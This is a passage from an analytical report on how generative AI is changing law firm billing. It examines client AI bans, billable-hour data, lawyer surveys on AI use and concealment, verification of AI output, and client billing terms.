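Zhang, Esposito and Yang offer an explanation that doesn't depend on how firms bill. In their model, the client decides for each matter whether its law firm may use AI. AI brings a fixed benefit, such as a faster result, and a risk that grows with the amount at stake. If a client values the benefit at $6,000 and puts the expected harm at 0.1% of a matter's value, it allows AI only on matters worth up to $6 million.

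An expensive firm then has two kinds of work. The model assumes that clients who bar AI are less sensitive to price, while clients who allow it are readier to move to a cheaper firm that uses AI well. If the expensive firm hasn't adopted AI itself, its most profitable markup over cost is

(*B* + *F*) / (*s* × *B* + *t* × *F*)

where *B* is the number of tasks on which clients bar AI, *F* is the number on which they allow it, and *s* and *t* are the shares of each that the firm loses for every extra dollar it charges.

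Suppose a task costs a firm $3,000, and each $100 added to the price loses it about 2% of the tasks where clients bar AI and 5% of the tasks where they allow it. With 50 tasks of each kind, the firm's most profitable markup is about $2,860, for a price of $5,860. Cheaper firms then improve their AI and win over many of the clients who allow it. Once those clients' tasks make up only a quarter of the firm's work, its most profitable markup is about $3,640 and its price $6,640, or 13% more, because its remaining clients are less sensitive to price on average.

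The firm in the model now does about 57 tasks instead of 100, and its profit on them is 27% lower. The Am Law 100's profits rose in 2025, so the model can't be the whole explanation. In the paper, growth in the total market can hold a firm's hours steady while its share falls. Thomson Reuters adds that the largest firms have moved toward complex deals for private equity clients, who pay the highest rates.

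A firm's average rate can also go up without any client paying more. If a firm sells 50 hours at $1,200 and 50 at $800, its average is $1,000. If it loses half of the cheaper hours, the average rises to $1,067.

Clients are moving some work to cheaper firms. The average Am Law 100 lawyer's standard rate passed $1,000 an hour in 2025, against about $600 elsewhere, and midsize firms' hours grew by nearly 5% in the second half of the year while the Am Law 100's grew by less than 2%. Thomson Reuters also says that clients paid less per hour for the average legal service than in 2024, even though the average firm's rates rose 7.3%. That is hard to believe of the whole market, though it may be true of particular clients or kinds of work. To offset a 7.3% rise, a client that split its hours evenly between $1,000 and $600 firms would have to cut the expensive firms' share to about 36%, and the hours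 data show a far smaller shift.

The part of the model that matters most for AI is untested. Zhang, Esposito and Yang don't claim that clients with the most valuable matters are actually more likely to bar AI, and their data don't show which clients allowed it. They also hold the cheaper firm's price fixed, though AI might well lower it. The movement of work to cheaper firms was already prominent in 2022 and 2023, so AI can't have started it. Companies don't appear to be hiring lawyers to do the work themselves either, since the share of privately employed lawyers working outside the legal industry was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes three of the legal AI benchmarks the paper cites. Yang led the development of those benchmarks, but the law-firm findings don't rely on them.

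### Which large firms use AI most

The paper also compares firms by how well they have integrated AI. Chambers Associate, a careers guide, sorted 64 firms into four tiers based on a survey of associates conducted between August 2025 and January 2026. Zhang, Esposito and Yang could match 41 of the firms to their 2024 revenue.

| AI integration tier | Firms in tier | Revenue per lawyer | Average number of lawyers |
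|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | 10 | $1.30 million | 2,030 |
| Excellent | 15 | $1.39 million | 1,652 |
| Strong | 25 | $1.51 million | 1,155 |
| Endorsed | 14 | $1.61 million | 1,410 |

The financial columns cover only firms with available figures. Firms with stronger AI integration tended to have lower revenue per lawyer (Spearman correlation 0.32, p = 0.04). A Spearman correlation compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, so 0.32 is a modest link with many exceptions.

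The authors suggest that firms with lower revenue per lawyer have more reason to cut costs because they compete for work that clients can easily move. Hourly billing may also explain the difference, since a firm that earns $1.61 million per lawyer gives up more revenue for each hour that AI saves and the firm can't resell. Harrington's point about comfortable partners would fit too, since partners at the richest firms feel the least need to change. Size could also matter, because the Elite firms are the largest and can spread the cost of software and training over more lawyers. The comparison can't separate these explanations or show what the same firms would do under fixed fees, because nearly all of them bill mainly by the hour. The tiers are also based on associates' opinions of their firms and don't measure how often anyone uses the tools or how much time they save.

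### Hours in practices where AI does well

If AI cuts billable time, the reduction should appear first in the practices where AI is most capable. Zhang, Esposito and Yang compared Thomson Reuters' hours for each practice with the share of criteria that Claude Sonnet 4.6 met on Harvey's benchmark in 2026.

| Practice | Criteria met by AI | Hours in 2022 (2019 = 100) | Change in hours, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
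| Patent litigation | 85.7% | 88 | −2.7% |
| Patent prosecution | 85.7% | 97 | −0.1% |
| Tax | 83.9% | 95 | −2.8% |
| Litigation | 82.4% | 99 | +8.8% |
| Bankruptcy | 81.9% | 86 | +4.3% |
| Corporate | 81.3% | 105 | +3.5% |
| Labor and employment | 80.9% | 100 | +5.3% |
| Real estate | 80.2% | 104 | −1.6% |

Hours fell in the three practices where AI scores highest, but those practices had already shrunk before 2022, when law firms had almost no generative AI. Across the eight practices, AI's score has a correlation of −0.65 with the level of hours in 2022 and only −0.36 with the change in hours afterward. Tax hours have since recovered, and intellectual property hours have been roughly flat.

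The scores are a weak guide because they span less than six points and both patent practices share one score. AI does worst on real estate in Harvey's benchmark, but on ContractBench, which the paper also uses, it did best on commercial leases, which are real estate work, so whether a practice looks exposed to AI depends on which tasks the testers chose.

The 2022–25 growth in litigation is the best candidate for the effect described earlier, in which cheaper briefs lead clients to order more. Tariff disputes and new regulation could also have caused the growth, and Thomson Reuters favors that explanation.

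### Small firms and Clio's figures

Clio, which sells practice-management software and AI tools to law firms, can see the billing records of tens of thousands of them. Its *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) reports that utilization, the share of an eight-hour day spent on billable work, rose from 28% in 2016 to 39% in 2025, and projects 42% for 2026. The projected increase is from about 3.1 billable hours a day to 3.4, or roughly 14 more minutes. Utilization had been rising by a little over one point a year on average, so three points in a year would be unusually fast. Clio calls it one of the largest gains in its ten years of data, which suggests that it has seen similar gains before, at least some of them probably without AI's help.

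Clio also reports that firms using its AI earn 8.1% more revenue per responsible lawyer than comparable firms that don't, or about $1,800 a month. This is limited evidence against the worry that AI shrinks hourly firms' revenue, because firms chose whether to buy the AI, and those that are growing, well managed and short of staff are the most likely to buy it. Clio matched the firms in some way, but matching can only account for differences that Clio can measure. It would be more convincing to compare the change in firms' revenue after they adopted AI with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later. Revenue per responsible lawyer might also rise because a firm hired paralegals or junior lawyers to work under the lawyer in charge.

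Clio's surveys suggest that larger firms are much more likely to increase revenue with AI. Clio's *Small Law Firms Lag Larger Peers on Using AI to Grow Revenue* reports that 71% of solo lawyers and 75% of small firms use AI for legal work, but fewer than 33% of them have increased revenue with it, compared with nearly 60% of the largest firms. Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* gives a figure of 39% for mid-sized firms that have increased revenue with AI. The survey covered nearly 3,000 legal professionals, including 1,202 Clio customers.

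The small firms' results fit the 20-hour example fairly well. 86% of solos and 78% of small firms made no change to their prices in response to AI, compared with 46% of the largest firms. According to a Clio report quoted by Law360, a lawyer who bills by the hour and finishes a five-hour task in one has effectively given the client "an 80% discount". A solo lawyer can recover that money only by finding more clients, and in a separate Clio report only 43% of solos said AI lets them take on more work, compared with 65% of mid-sized firms.

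Factors other than billing may explain part of the gap. Small firms rely more on general chatbots and seldom have an IT department, and Blake reports that only 26% of solo practitioners have a clear policy on using AI in client matters, against 95% of firms with at least 150 lawyers. The mix of respondents may also contribute. The survey included paralegals and administrators, and a paralegal at a 500-lawyer firm has to guess how AI affected revenue, while a solo lawyer can check the firm's accounts. A "pricing change" also doesn't have to mean a move away from hourly billing, since it could be an increase in the hourly rate.

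Clio advises small firms to move to flat fees, which 71% of clients prefer, and to use specialized legal AI. Clio sells such AI, but its advice on fees agrees with the 20-hour example, at least for firms that can fill the time they save with other work.

### Hourly, fixed-fee and contingency practices

Small firms do not appear to be leaving hourly billing faster, which suggests that AI is not driving the change. Law360 reports, from Clio data, that the share of solo lawyers who bill only by the hour fell from 55% in 2019 to 50%, and the share of small firms from 53% to 43%. More recent data show a slight move back toward hourly billing. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) describes data from more than 60,000 mostly American firms that use billing and payment software from the company 8am. In the first half of 2026, 47.7% of them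 billed entirely by the hour, up from 46.6% a year earlier, and flat fees fell from 16% to 15% of invoices.

The choice of fee depends mostly on the type of work. Flat fees made up 87.7% of invoices at traffic firms, 64% at immigration firms and about half in bankruptcy and criminal defense, but only 10% in business law, 6.7% in civil litigation and 2.8% in family law. Immigration work involves many repetitive forms and letters, which AI handles well, so immigration lawyers on flat fees should be among the first to profit from it. Yet the flat-fee share at immigration firms was down from 68.4% the year before.

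The 8am data don't record who uses AI, and Thomson Reuters' practice figures leave out contingency matters. Best Law Firms' *Law Firms Embrace AFAs, But Clients Want More Flexibility* found that 62% of firms accept contingency fees and 50% accept fixed fees, but a firm that accepts fixed fees may do very little fixed-fee work. None of these sources compares AI use across fee types, so the theory's simplest prediction, that fixed-fee and contingency firms adopt AI first, has no direct test. A company such as Clio could run one without much difficulty by comparing how often flat-fee and hourly firms of the same size and practice area open its AI tool.

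The United Kingdom and Ireland offer an indirect comparison with the United States. Clio's *Legal AI Use Is Widespread in UK&I, But Integration Challenges Remain* (2026) reports that fixed fees cover 53% of matters there and hourly billing only 32%. Casual use of AI may be higher there than in the United States, since 89% of legal professionals use it in some capacity. But only 27% of firms have embedded it widely, nearly the same as the 28% of American firms with 20 or more lawyers that report full implementation. If hourly billing were the main obstacle to AI, British and Irish firms should be well ahead on both measures.

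The comparison is crude because the questions differ, the American figure leaves out small firms, and, according to Clio's *The 2026 Legal Insights Report* (2026), the British and Irish figures come from a survey of 513 legal professionals, not from billing records. Clio also counts matters, so a fixed-fee will counts as much as a two-year lawsuit, while Thomson Reuters' 90% hourly share for US corporate work is a share of dollars. Clio suggests that British and Irish firms are changing their pricing because AI compresses their hours, but it has no earlier survey of the region for comparison, and many of those fixed fees may predate the software.

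In the same survey, 81% of firms said they tell clients about AI use at least occasionally, but only 7% of clients remembered a lawyer volunteering this information. The two groups weren't describing the same matters, and "occasionally" could mean rarely. Still, disclosure seems limited in a market where most matters have a fixed price, which fits the earlier point that fixed-fee firms can keep quiet about AI without falsifying anything.

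### Why rising hours have several explanations

Optimists and pessimists can both cite the growth in billable hours as evidence for their view. If a lawyer recorded 60 hours on ten matters last month and 66 hours this month, there are at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | Matters | Recorded hours per matter | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resold time | 15 | 4.4 | AI cut the work on each matter, and the lawyer took on five more |
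| More demand | 11 | 6.0 | One more client called, and AI made no difference |
| Better time capture | 10 | 6.6 | The lawyer always worked 6.6 hours but used to forget to record some of them |
| Padding | 10 | 6.6 | AI cut the necessary work to 4 hours, and the lawyer filled the rest with doubtful research |

The table uses invented figures. Every row totals 66 hours, so Thomson Reuters' measure of demand and Clio's utilization rate would be the same in each. The number of matters distinguishes resold time and new demand from the other cases, but better time capture and padding look identical even in a firm's full billing records.

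Each explanation has some support. Thomson Reuters describes new demand in 2025, and LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) credits part of the 2026 growth to AI-related work. If that means advising companies on AI deals and regulation, AI is adding to lawyers' hours regardless of how using it affects the time their work takes. The mid-sized firms that told Clio they can take on more work are describing resold time. Time capture could also explain the 14 extra minutes a day, which is about what a lawyer would gain by recording two phone calls that used to go unbilled. Software that logs work automatically could do that without making anyone faster.

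Firms can also bill more without recording more. In the 8am data, firms with 11 or more employees billed nearly 12% more hours in the first half of 2026 while recording slightly fewer, because the share of recorded time that reached an invoice rose from 44% to 49%. AI may have removed time that firms used to write off, as Thomson Reuters believes it does for associates, or the firms may have become stricter about sending bills. Solo lawyers recorded nearly 9% more hours but billed a slightly smaller share of them.

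Padding is the hardest to find because the lawyers who do it have reason to hide it. Clients who suspected it would dispute more of their bills, and realization would fall. 8am (2026), citing Wells Fargo's figures for the first quarter of 2026, reports that large firms' realization fell by nearly 3% and their uncollected fees grew by nearly 17%, while revenue rose by more than 13%. But clients facing rate increases of 7% a year might also pay late or dispute honest bills. Firms could find out more by comparing lawyers' time entries with the AI tool's logs. If the log shows a finished draft at 10:05 and the invoice shows six hours of drafting that day, the firm should ask what work the lawyer did after 10:05.

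## What lawyers report about using and disclosing AI

An invoice doesn't show whether the work needed the hours billed, but the lawyer who sent it probably knows. In 2025 and 2026, several organizations asked lawyers how they use AI, how much time it saves and, less often, whom they tell about it. These surveys are more reliable on whether lawyers use AI than on whether they hide it, because lawyers have more reason to lie about overbilling than about using ChatGPT.

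### How many lawyers use AI, and what it saves them

The software company 8am (2026) surveyed more than 1,300 legal professionals in September and October 2025. Of these, 69% used general-purpose generative AI such as ChatGPT for work, up from 31% a year earlier. LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 28% used AI every day and 19% never did. Only 46% of their firms had adopted general-purpose AI, 54% offered no training in responsible use and planned none, and 43% had no AI policy and no plans to write one. Just 9% had a written policy that they enforced.

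Among people who used AI, 38% said it saved them one to five hours a week, 14% said six to ten, and 9% said more than ten. Another 33% said it improved their work without saving time, and 6% saw no benefit. The average saving is about 3.6 hours a week, using the middle of each range and 18 hours for the few who saved 16 or more. If AI saves a quarter of the time on a task, as in the Minnesota and Michigan trial, a lawyer would have to use it on about 14 hours of work a week to save that much, which is plausible.

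Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, calculates that a lawyer who saves six to ten hours a week at $300 an hour loses $86,000 to $144,000 a year. That is true only if the lawyer would have billed every saved hour and finds no other billable work to fill the time. According to Clio, lawyers at its customer firms bill about three hours of an eight-hour day. A lawyer who bills 15 or 16 hours a week would lose nearly a quarter of their revenue by saving 3.6 billed hours, but would lose none by saving 3.6 hours of unbilled email and administration.

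### Who answers the surveys

Of 8am's respondents, 45% were solo practitioners, 38% worked at firms of two to five lawyers, and only 3% worked at firms with more than 50. Paralegals and support staff made up over a third of all respondents.

People also choose whether to answer. If half of all lawyers used AI, and users were twice as likely as non-users to answer a survey about it, two-thirds of the respondents would be users, which is close to 8am's figure. Surveying more people in the same way wouldn't correct this overestimate. 8am's questionnaire also covered access to justice and the rule of law, which may have attracted some lawyers with no interest in AI.

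Most of the survey sponsors sell legal software, including 8am, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and Wolters Kluwer. The State Bar of Texas has no AI product to promote, so its survey provides a check on theirs. *Texas Attorneys' AI Use More Than Doubled Since 2024* (2026) reports that use rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), based on 506 attorneys, found that 70% of those at law firms used AI at least once a week. Vendors therefore don't seem to have exaggerated adoption by much. They have more influence over which questions are asked, and many of their questions concern problems that their products are meant to solve.

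### What happens to the saved time

In 8am's summary of its findings, a quarter of respondents expected firms to bill fewer hours per matter, 22% expected more fixed or other alternative fees, 27% expected little or no change, and 26% were unsure. The summary doesn't show what firms did with the hours AI saved.

Lawyers in Wolters Kluwer's *Making legal AI work* (2026) expected much more change than those in 8am's survey. There, 57% of law firm respondents and 62% of those in corporate legal departments believed AI would significantly reduce the use of the billable hour. Part of the gap may come from the questions. 8am's four answers add up to 100%, so someone who expected both fewer hours and more fixed fees apparently had to pick one. Those two answers total 47%, not far below 57%. Solo lawyers who already charge flat fees may also expect less change. These are all predictions, and lawyers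 have been predicting the end of hourly billing for decades.

Wolters Kluwer also found that 52% of respondents had seen additional revenue since their organizations adopted AI. This doesn't show that firms can save hours without losing revenue, because the question covered any increase since adoption, whether or not AI caused it. Large US firms raised their rates by 7% or more in 2025, so most would have earned more that year with or without AI. Dean Sonderegger, who runs Wolters Kluwer's software business for corporate legal departments, described the problem for firms that bill by the hour: "If I spend less time, I'm charging you less money."

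*Survey of Law Firm Attorneys*, a market research report, provides the most direct evidence on saved time. About 67% of attorneys said AI had made them more productive, most commonly by 5–10%, but 58% said their billable hours were largely unchanged. Only 14% reported higher profits, though the share was 31% at firms with 1,000 or more attorneys. As in the market data, hours could be unchanged because of resold time, padding or fewer write-offs.

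### Interviews at ten large firms

The small-firm surveys provide little information about the firms that earn the most from leverage. The Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession covered such firms by interviewing people at ten Am Law 100 firms, who could speak anonymously. The study is undated but cites an October 2024 survey, so the interviews may predate current tools.

All the interviewees agreed that AI would increase productivity dramatically. In their best example, the system for answering complaints, a firm that bills by the hour would charge for one six-minute unit instead of 160. The system takes three or four minutes, which can hardly include time for a lawyer to read the result, so the true saving must be smaller.

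The study reports no fall in total hours at any of the ten firms. AI hadn't affected associate hiring, and one firm had just hired its largest class ever. AI could still have greatly reduced the time spent on some tasks if those tasks are a small part of the work. For example, if answering complaints takes up 2% of a firm's hours, eliminating that work would reduce the total by 2%, and ordinary growth would hide the drop. Firms had also abandoned many pilot projects that didn't work.

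None of the firms planned to charge clients directly for its AI spending. One interviewee expected the added value to be "captured/built into higher rates", the strategy Perlin predicts. The firms were also working on fixed fees, but none thought it could estimate and price the work well enough yet. Hourly billing may survive partly because quoting a fixed price is risky for a firm that can't predict how long a matter will take.

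Half of the firms would consider taking on lower-margin work that now goes elsewhere if AI made it efficient enough. They could spend some of the saved hours on this work, though at a lower price. The interviewees were in charge of introducing AI, so they had reason to describe it as powerful.

### Credit for time spent learning AI

Time spent learning AI doesn't normally count toward an associate's hours target, but in 2025 Ropes & Gray, a large Boston-based firm, changed this for its first-year associates. According to Above the Law's *The Grace To Dabble* (2025), they can count up to 400 hours of AI training and experimentation toward their annual requirement of 1,900, though the firm can't bill clients for that time. Qualifying activities include learning the firm's tools, evaluating new ones and writing prompts for client projects, according to the Law Gazette. The firm was extending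 the program to its other offices, including in the UK.

Ropes & Gray (2026) described a competition in which 25 teams of summer and first-year associates built AI tools for legal work and received full credit for their hours. Elizabeth Reza, a partner, said the credit "put it on the same page as all the other work".

At the $600 rate and 85.6% realization used earlier, 400 hours would be worth about $205,000 per associate. The firm's actual cost is probably much lower. Above the Law points out that many clients refuse to pay for first-year associates at all, so the firm may be crediting hours it couldn't have sold.

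Associates get credit for learning the software, but if they then work faster with it, they still have to replace the hours they save. The first-year program removes one drawback of using AI but leaves the larger one, which recurs on every assignment.

Other firms have smaller programs or none. Holtzman Vogel lets associates in their first three years count up to 100 hours a year of AI training. A&O Shearman set a 2,000-hour threshold for bonuses in 2024, and Bloomberg Law's *A&O Shearman Targets 2,000-Hour Mark for Associate Bonuses* (2024) reports that lawyers could get some credit toward it for "investment hours", including training. Eversheds Sutherland has urged its staff to spend at least two hours a week of their own time learning AI tools, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Ramps Up AI Training to Combat Breach Threats, Misuses* (2026). That is about 100 hours a year, the most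 that Holtzman Vogel credits.

Polsinelli's chair, Chase Simmons, refuses to give lawyers billing credit for AI training. In Bloomberg Law's *Why Polsinelli Lawyers Won't Get Billing Credit for AI Training* (2026), Simmons said that if a lawyer needs motivation to learn AI now, the firm has other things to worry about. He also said that 90% of the firm's lawyers had used one of its legal technology platforms and around 65% used them every day. If these figures are right, a firm can get its lawyers to use AI without giving them billing credit for training, but the figures don't show how many of those lawyers learned in the evening, after meeting their targets.

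The British firm Shoosmiths paid staff for using AI rather than for learning about it. City AM's *Law firm Shoosmiths ties bonuses to AI usage* reports that it promised staff a shared £1 million bonus, about 1% of each person's salary, if the firm sent one million prompts to Microsoft Copilot in a year. It reached the target four months early, according to Solicitor News' *Staff cash in as firms reward AI adoption and employee ownership*. The Chinese medical device company in the earlier study also counted queries, and many of its employees sent useless ones to meet their quota. Shoosmiths' staff had less reason to send useless prompts, because the target covered the whole firm and one person's extra prompts hardly affected the bonus. The prompt count doesn't measure how many prompts were useful or whether anyone checked the answers.

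### Use hidden from clients

Lawyers can hide their use of AI from the client, the employer or the court. Bloomberg Law (2026) surveyed 760 practitioners, and four in ten of those at law firms said their firms don't disclose attorneys' AI use on client bills. This is the closest any of these surveys comes to measuring concealment from clients, but a firm that leaves AI off the bill isn't necessarily hiding it. The firm might mention AI in its engagement letter instead, and the ABA's guidance doesn't require disclosure in every case. Some respondents, such as junior associates, may never see the final bill.

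Law firms may also fail to tell clients how many hours AI saved because they don't know. *The great AI disconnect* (Warren, 2026) reports a Thomson Reuters survey in which 85% of law firm respondents said their organizations weren't measuring the return on AI or weren't sure whether they were. In the same survey, 68% of corporate lawyers didn't know whether their outside firms used AI.

Some firms say that savings from AI go to the client. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, two officials at Norton Rose Fulbright said that the firm passes on these savings and bills only for hours worked. Clients can't easily confirm this. No survey appears to have asked lawyers whether, after using AI, they billed for more time than they worked.

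### Use hidden from employers

Surveys have paid more attention to lawyers' use of AI tools their firms haven't approved, often called shadow AI. In March and April 2026, Thomson Reuters surveyed 1,816 professionals in 62 countries, including accountants and compliance staff as well as lawyers. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026) reports that a third used unapproved AI, as did 41% of those who thought their organization was moving too slowly. Artificial Lawyer doubts that many lawyers at major organizations do this with client work, because they would be fired if caught. That fear would also make them reluctant to admit it in a survey.

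Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026) reported a higher rate, with 59% of British fee earners (solicitors, legal executives and paralegals) saying they had used unapproved AI tools for client work. Yet 68% of firm leaders said they could see all AI use at their firms. Some of those leaders are probably wrong, because otherwise nearly all the unapproved use would have to come from the other 32% of firms. But the survey covered only 100 fee earners and 100 leaders, and Access Legal sells approved alternatives.

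8am infers from its own data that many legal professionals use AI "without their firms' blessing", because 69% of individuals use general-purpose tools and only 46% of firms have adopted them. This inference is weak because nearly half of the respondents were solo practitioners, who don't need an employer's approval. A solo lawyer who uses ChatGPT might reasonably say that the "firm" hasn't implemented it. Many other respondents work at firms with no AI policy, which neither approve nor prohibit its use.

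People who used unapproved tools mostly gave heavy workloads and slow employers as their reasons. Hourly billing could produce a different kind of concealment, in which an associate uses an approved tool, finishes early and lets the partner believe the work took all day. The figures for shadow AI wouldn't include this associate, because the tool was approved. None of these surveys reports how often this happens.

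### Use hidden from courts

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to give a figure for lawyers who hid AI use from a judge. Law360 found double-digit growth in the share of attorneys using AI to prepare court filings, but most of that use isn't concealment. Not disclosing AI use counts as hiding it only if the court requires disclosure or the judge asks. New York now discourages courts from requiring disclosure, while California's new statute requires it, so not disclosing could be proper in New York but a violation in California.

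Researchers would also have to get lawyers to admit misconduct in a survey. They sometimes do this by giving half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I use AI to draft emails", and asking only how many are true. The other half get the same four plus "I have used AI in a filing without making a required disclosure". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.1, about 20% of the second group have done it, and no individual has confessed. With 1,300 respondents, however, the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points either way, so the method would miss a practice that only 5% of lawyers engage in. It would work better for bill padding, if that is common.

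### Who checks the output

Lawyers are becoming more worried about errors as they use AI more. LexisNexis' *Scaling up* (2026) surveyed 543 legal professionals in the UK, and 83% were concerned about inaccurate or invented output, up from 57% in early 2024. Wrong answers were also the top worry of the firm lawyers in Law360's survey. Among those lawyers who used AI three or more times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73% to 51% in a year. Some of that fall may reflect newcomers who used to avoid AI, since the group grew from 27% to 47% of firm lawyers.

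The lawyers and technology directors LexisNexis interviewed largely agreed on who should check AI output. Gerrit Beckhaus, a partner at Freshfields, said a qualified lawyer must remain accountable for the work. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland wanted both the person who used the tool and a supervisor to check the output, with more scrutiny for riskier work. Tony Randle of Shoosmiths said lawyers should be able to show how they verified the output, though the firm's prompt bonus didn't measure verification. These interviewees were describing what firms should do, and they have a professional interest in making AI look safe.

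The usual practice of partners reviewing associates' work may not fit the way lawyers use AI. In the LexisNexis survey, 62% of leaders used AI for drafting, compared with 51% of juniors. When a partner produces the draft, the person best placed to check it is often an associate, who may hesitate to tell the partner that the brief misdescribes a case. Solo practitioners, who made up 45% of 8am's sample, may have had no second reader.

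None of these surveys reports whether lawyers record the time they spend checking AI output or write it off. The figures for time saved are also ambiguous, because a respondent who says AI saves five hours a week may or may not have subtracted the hours spent reading its output. Some of the 33% in 8am's survey who got better work but saved no time may have spent as long checking as AI saved them elsewhere. One in-house legal leader told LexisNexis that reviewing AI output can take as long as drafting the document oneself. If the same is true of a brief, a firm that checks properly would bill about as many hours as before, and a much shorter bill could mean that nobody read the cited cases.

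## Client billing terms, invoices and court fee disputes

A client who gets a shorter bill may not know that AI is the reason. In a 2025 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel and Everlaw, a litigation software company, 59% of in-house legal staff didn't know whether their law firms were using generative AI on their matters. Barker, in *Stat(s) Of The Week*, reports that 80% neither encouraged nor required firms to use it, yet 61% were somewhat or very likely to push back on how firms price their work.

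### What clients know about their firms' AI

Everlaw published a similar survey in October 2026, this time with Wakefield Research. Of 300 American in-house professionals, 13% reported significant savings from their outside firms' use of AI, 56% moderate savings, 23% slight savings and 8% none. *New Research* (Pasternak, 2026), Everlaw's own summary, concludes that clients now know their firms use AI and that firms are passing the savings on.

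That would be a very fast change, and the two surveys can't establish it because their samples are quite different. The 2025 edition had 657 respondents in 30 countries. In Thomson Reuters' 2026 survey, 68% of corporate lawyers still didn't know whether their outside firms used AI. The three groups who reported savings add up to 92%, which is also the share Pasternak gives for respondents with measurable savings of any kind, including those from doing more work themselves. If both figures come from one question, some of the savings that firms "passed along" may come from work that clients stopped sending them.

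But clients are better able to judge a bill than before. Everlaw's *In-House Innovation Report* (2026) puts generative AI use in legal departments at 86%, up from 52% in 2025 and 23% in 2024. An in-house lawyer who has drafted a supply contract with AI in forty minutes has some idea of how long the work should take, which Johnson thought clients lacked.

Of the respondents who use law firms, 54% said AI had already led them to send out less work, and another 44% expected to cut back within a year. Law firms' total hours still grew in 2025 and the first half of 2026. A company that cuts its outside work by 1% counts the same in the survey as one that cuts it by half. Intentions are also a poor guide to spending. Above the Law describes a survey of 135 large companies' legal departments in which the share planning to spend more on outside firms fell from 58% to 37% in a year, but hours didn't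 fall.

Gloria Lee, Everlaw's chief legal officer, expects the cuts to fall mostly on tasks for which clients need a firm's labor more than its expertise. Some of that work comes back to the firms as checking. Alexander Behrens, a partner at A&O Shearman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that clients are hiring law firms just to check work done by AI, which puts lawyers in a position like an insurer's. The fees may be low for the risk. If a firm charges $2,000 for four hours of checking and would owe the client $150,000 for missing a serious error, the fee covers the expected loss only if the chance of a miss is below about 1.3%, and that leaves nothing for the lawyer's salary.

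### Terms in outside counsel guidelines

Large clients usually write their billing terms into outside counsel guidelines, which they may send to a firm in addition to the firm's own engagement letter. According to Law360, these guidelines usually cover fees, expenses, budgets, electronic billing and staffing. Clients enforce the guidelines by withholding payment. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), a study of invoice checking, used sample guidelines adapted from common practice that include the sentence "Any invoices that do not comply with these guidelines may not be paid."

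Most client guidelines do not yet deal adequately with AI, according to Conventus Law. They often don't cover which tools a firm may use, how it reviews AI-written text before the client sees it, or how it records its use. Conventus Law considers a clause like "use AI responsibly" too vague to help. Clients acted sooner on who pays for the software, and Thomson Reuters found them settling this through their guidelines even before the ABA's 2024 opinion addressed it. Some clients demand that firms adopt AI and in some cases refuse to pay for work done with it, according to a Thomson Reuters (2026) report from the Legalweek conference.

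The exact wording of a refusal matters greatly. The table shows how four possible terms would apply to the earlier brief, which takes 20 hours without AI and 8 hours with it, including 4 hours of checking, assuming the firm records its hours and AI use truthfully.

| The client pays for | By hand | With AI, checked | With AI, unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time worked | $10,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
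| All time except drafting done with AI | $10,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| All time except checking AI output | $10,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| No more than 8 hours for such a brief | $4,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

A client's refusal to pay for drafting done with AI gives the firm an $8,000 incentive to write the brief by hand, though the client probably sees it as a way to claim the savings. The refusal also rewards firms for not disclosing AI use, because a firm that works 8 hours and doesn't mention the software collects $4,000 instead of $2,000 without falsifying any time entries. A firm that does disclose its AI use is paid only for checking, which gives it a strong incentive to check.

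If the client instead refuses to pay for checking, the firm is tempted to skip it, as the earlier thresholds showed. The last term works better than either. Under it, a firm that writes the brief by hand earns only $200 an hour, so it gains from using AI and has no reason to hide its use. The client still pays for the cases the associate reads. But the client has to know that 8 hours is about right, and if the limit were too low, the firm would cut checking first.

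An hourly firm with time to spare loses little from a ban on AI, but the ban matters more to an associate with a brief due at midnight. Associates who break the ban can't write "checked AI citations, 2 hours" on the time sheet without admitting what they did, so they tend either to skip the checking or to leave it off the time sheet.

Hourly firms may be reluctant to follow consent requirements, because asking clients for permission to use AI reveals that briefs now take less time. The model policy from the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, gives clients a right to know how a firm uses generative AI on their matters and, in some circumstances, to opt out or to give written consent first. The policy exempts firm-wide systems such as automated billing, so a client that has opted out of AI may still receive an invoice that AI helped prepare.

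The same model policy requires the client's informed written consent when the firm can't reasonably take full professional responsibility for what the AI produces. A company that wants a rough summary of 10,000 old contracts might well consent. Nick West, a partner at the London firm Mishcon de Reya, told the Inquirer that some clients might say they need only "90% quality", though a firm can't always responsibly lower its standards. A client can't give this consent for a court filing, because the signing lawyer certifies the filing to the court.

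Milder terms only require firms to disclose their use of AI. Everlaw's *Setting Expectations for GenAI Usage and Pricing with Outside Counsel* recommends "light-touch" disclosure requirements in guidelines, requests for proposals or the opening discussions of a matter. Disclosure alone doesn't reduce the firm's pay, but the firm will expect the client to ask for a discount afterwards. The firm can also satisfy a loosely worded term with a sentence about using AI "where appropriate".

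Ford, by contrast, is looking for firms that use AI to deliver what it needs and backing away from those that don't, according to an article by its general counsel, Steven Croley, reported in Bloomberg Law's *Firms Aim to Show Clients the AI Way* (2026). A firm that might lose the whole client has a much stronger reason to adopt AI than one that might lose 12 billable hours on a brief. It also has a reason to exaggerate its use, and usage counts are easy to inflate.

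A client that wants checked work could agree to pay for verification on condition that the invoice lists who did it and which cases they read. If a brief cites 40 cases and the invoice shows half an hour of checking, the checker spent an average of 45 seconds on each, which is long enough to confirm that a case exists but not to read it.

### Three banks ask for the savings

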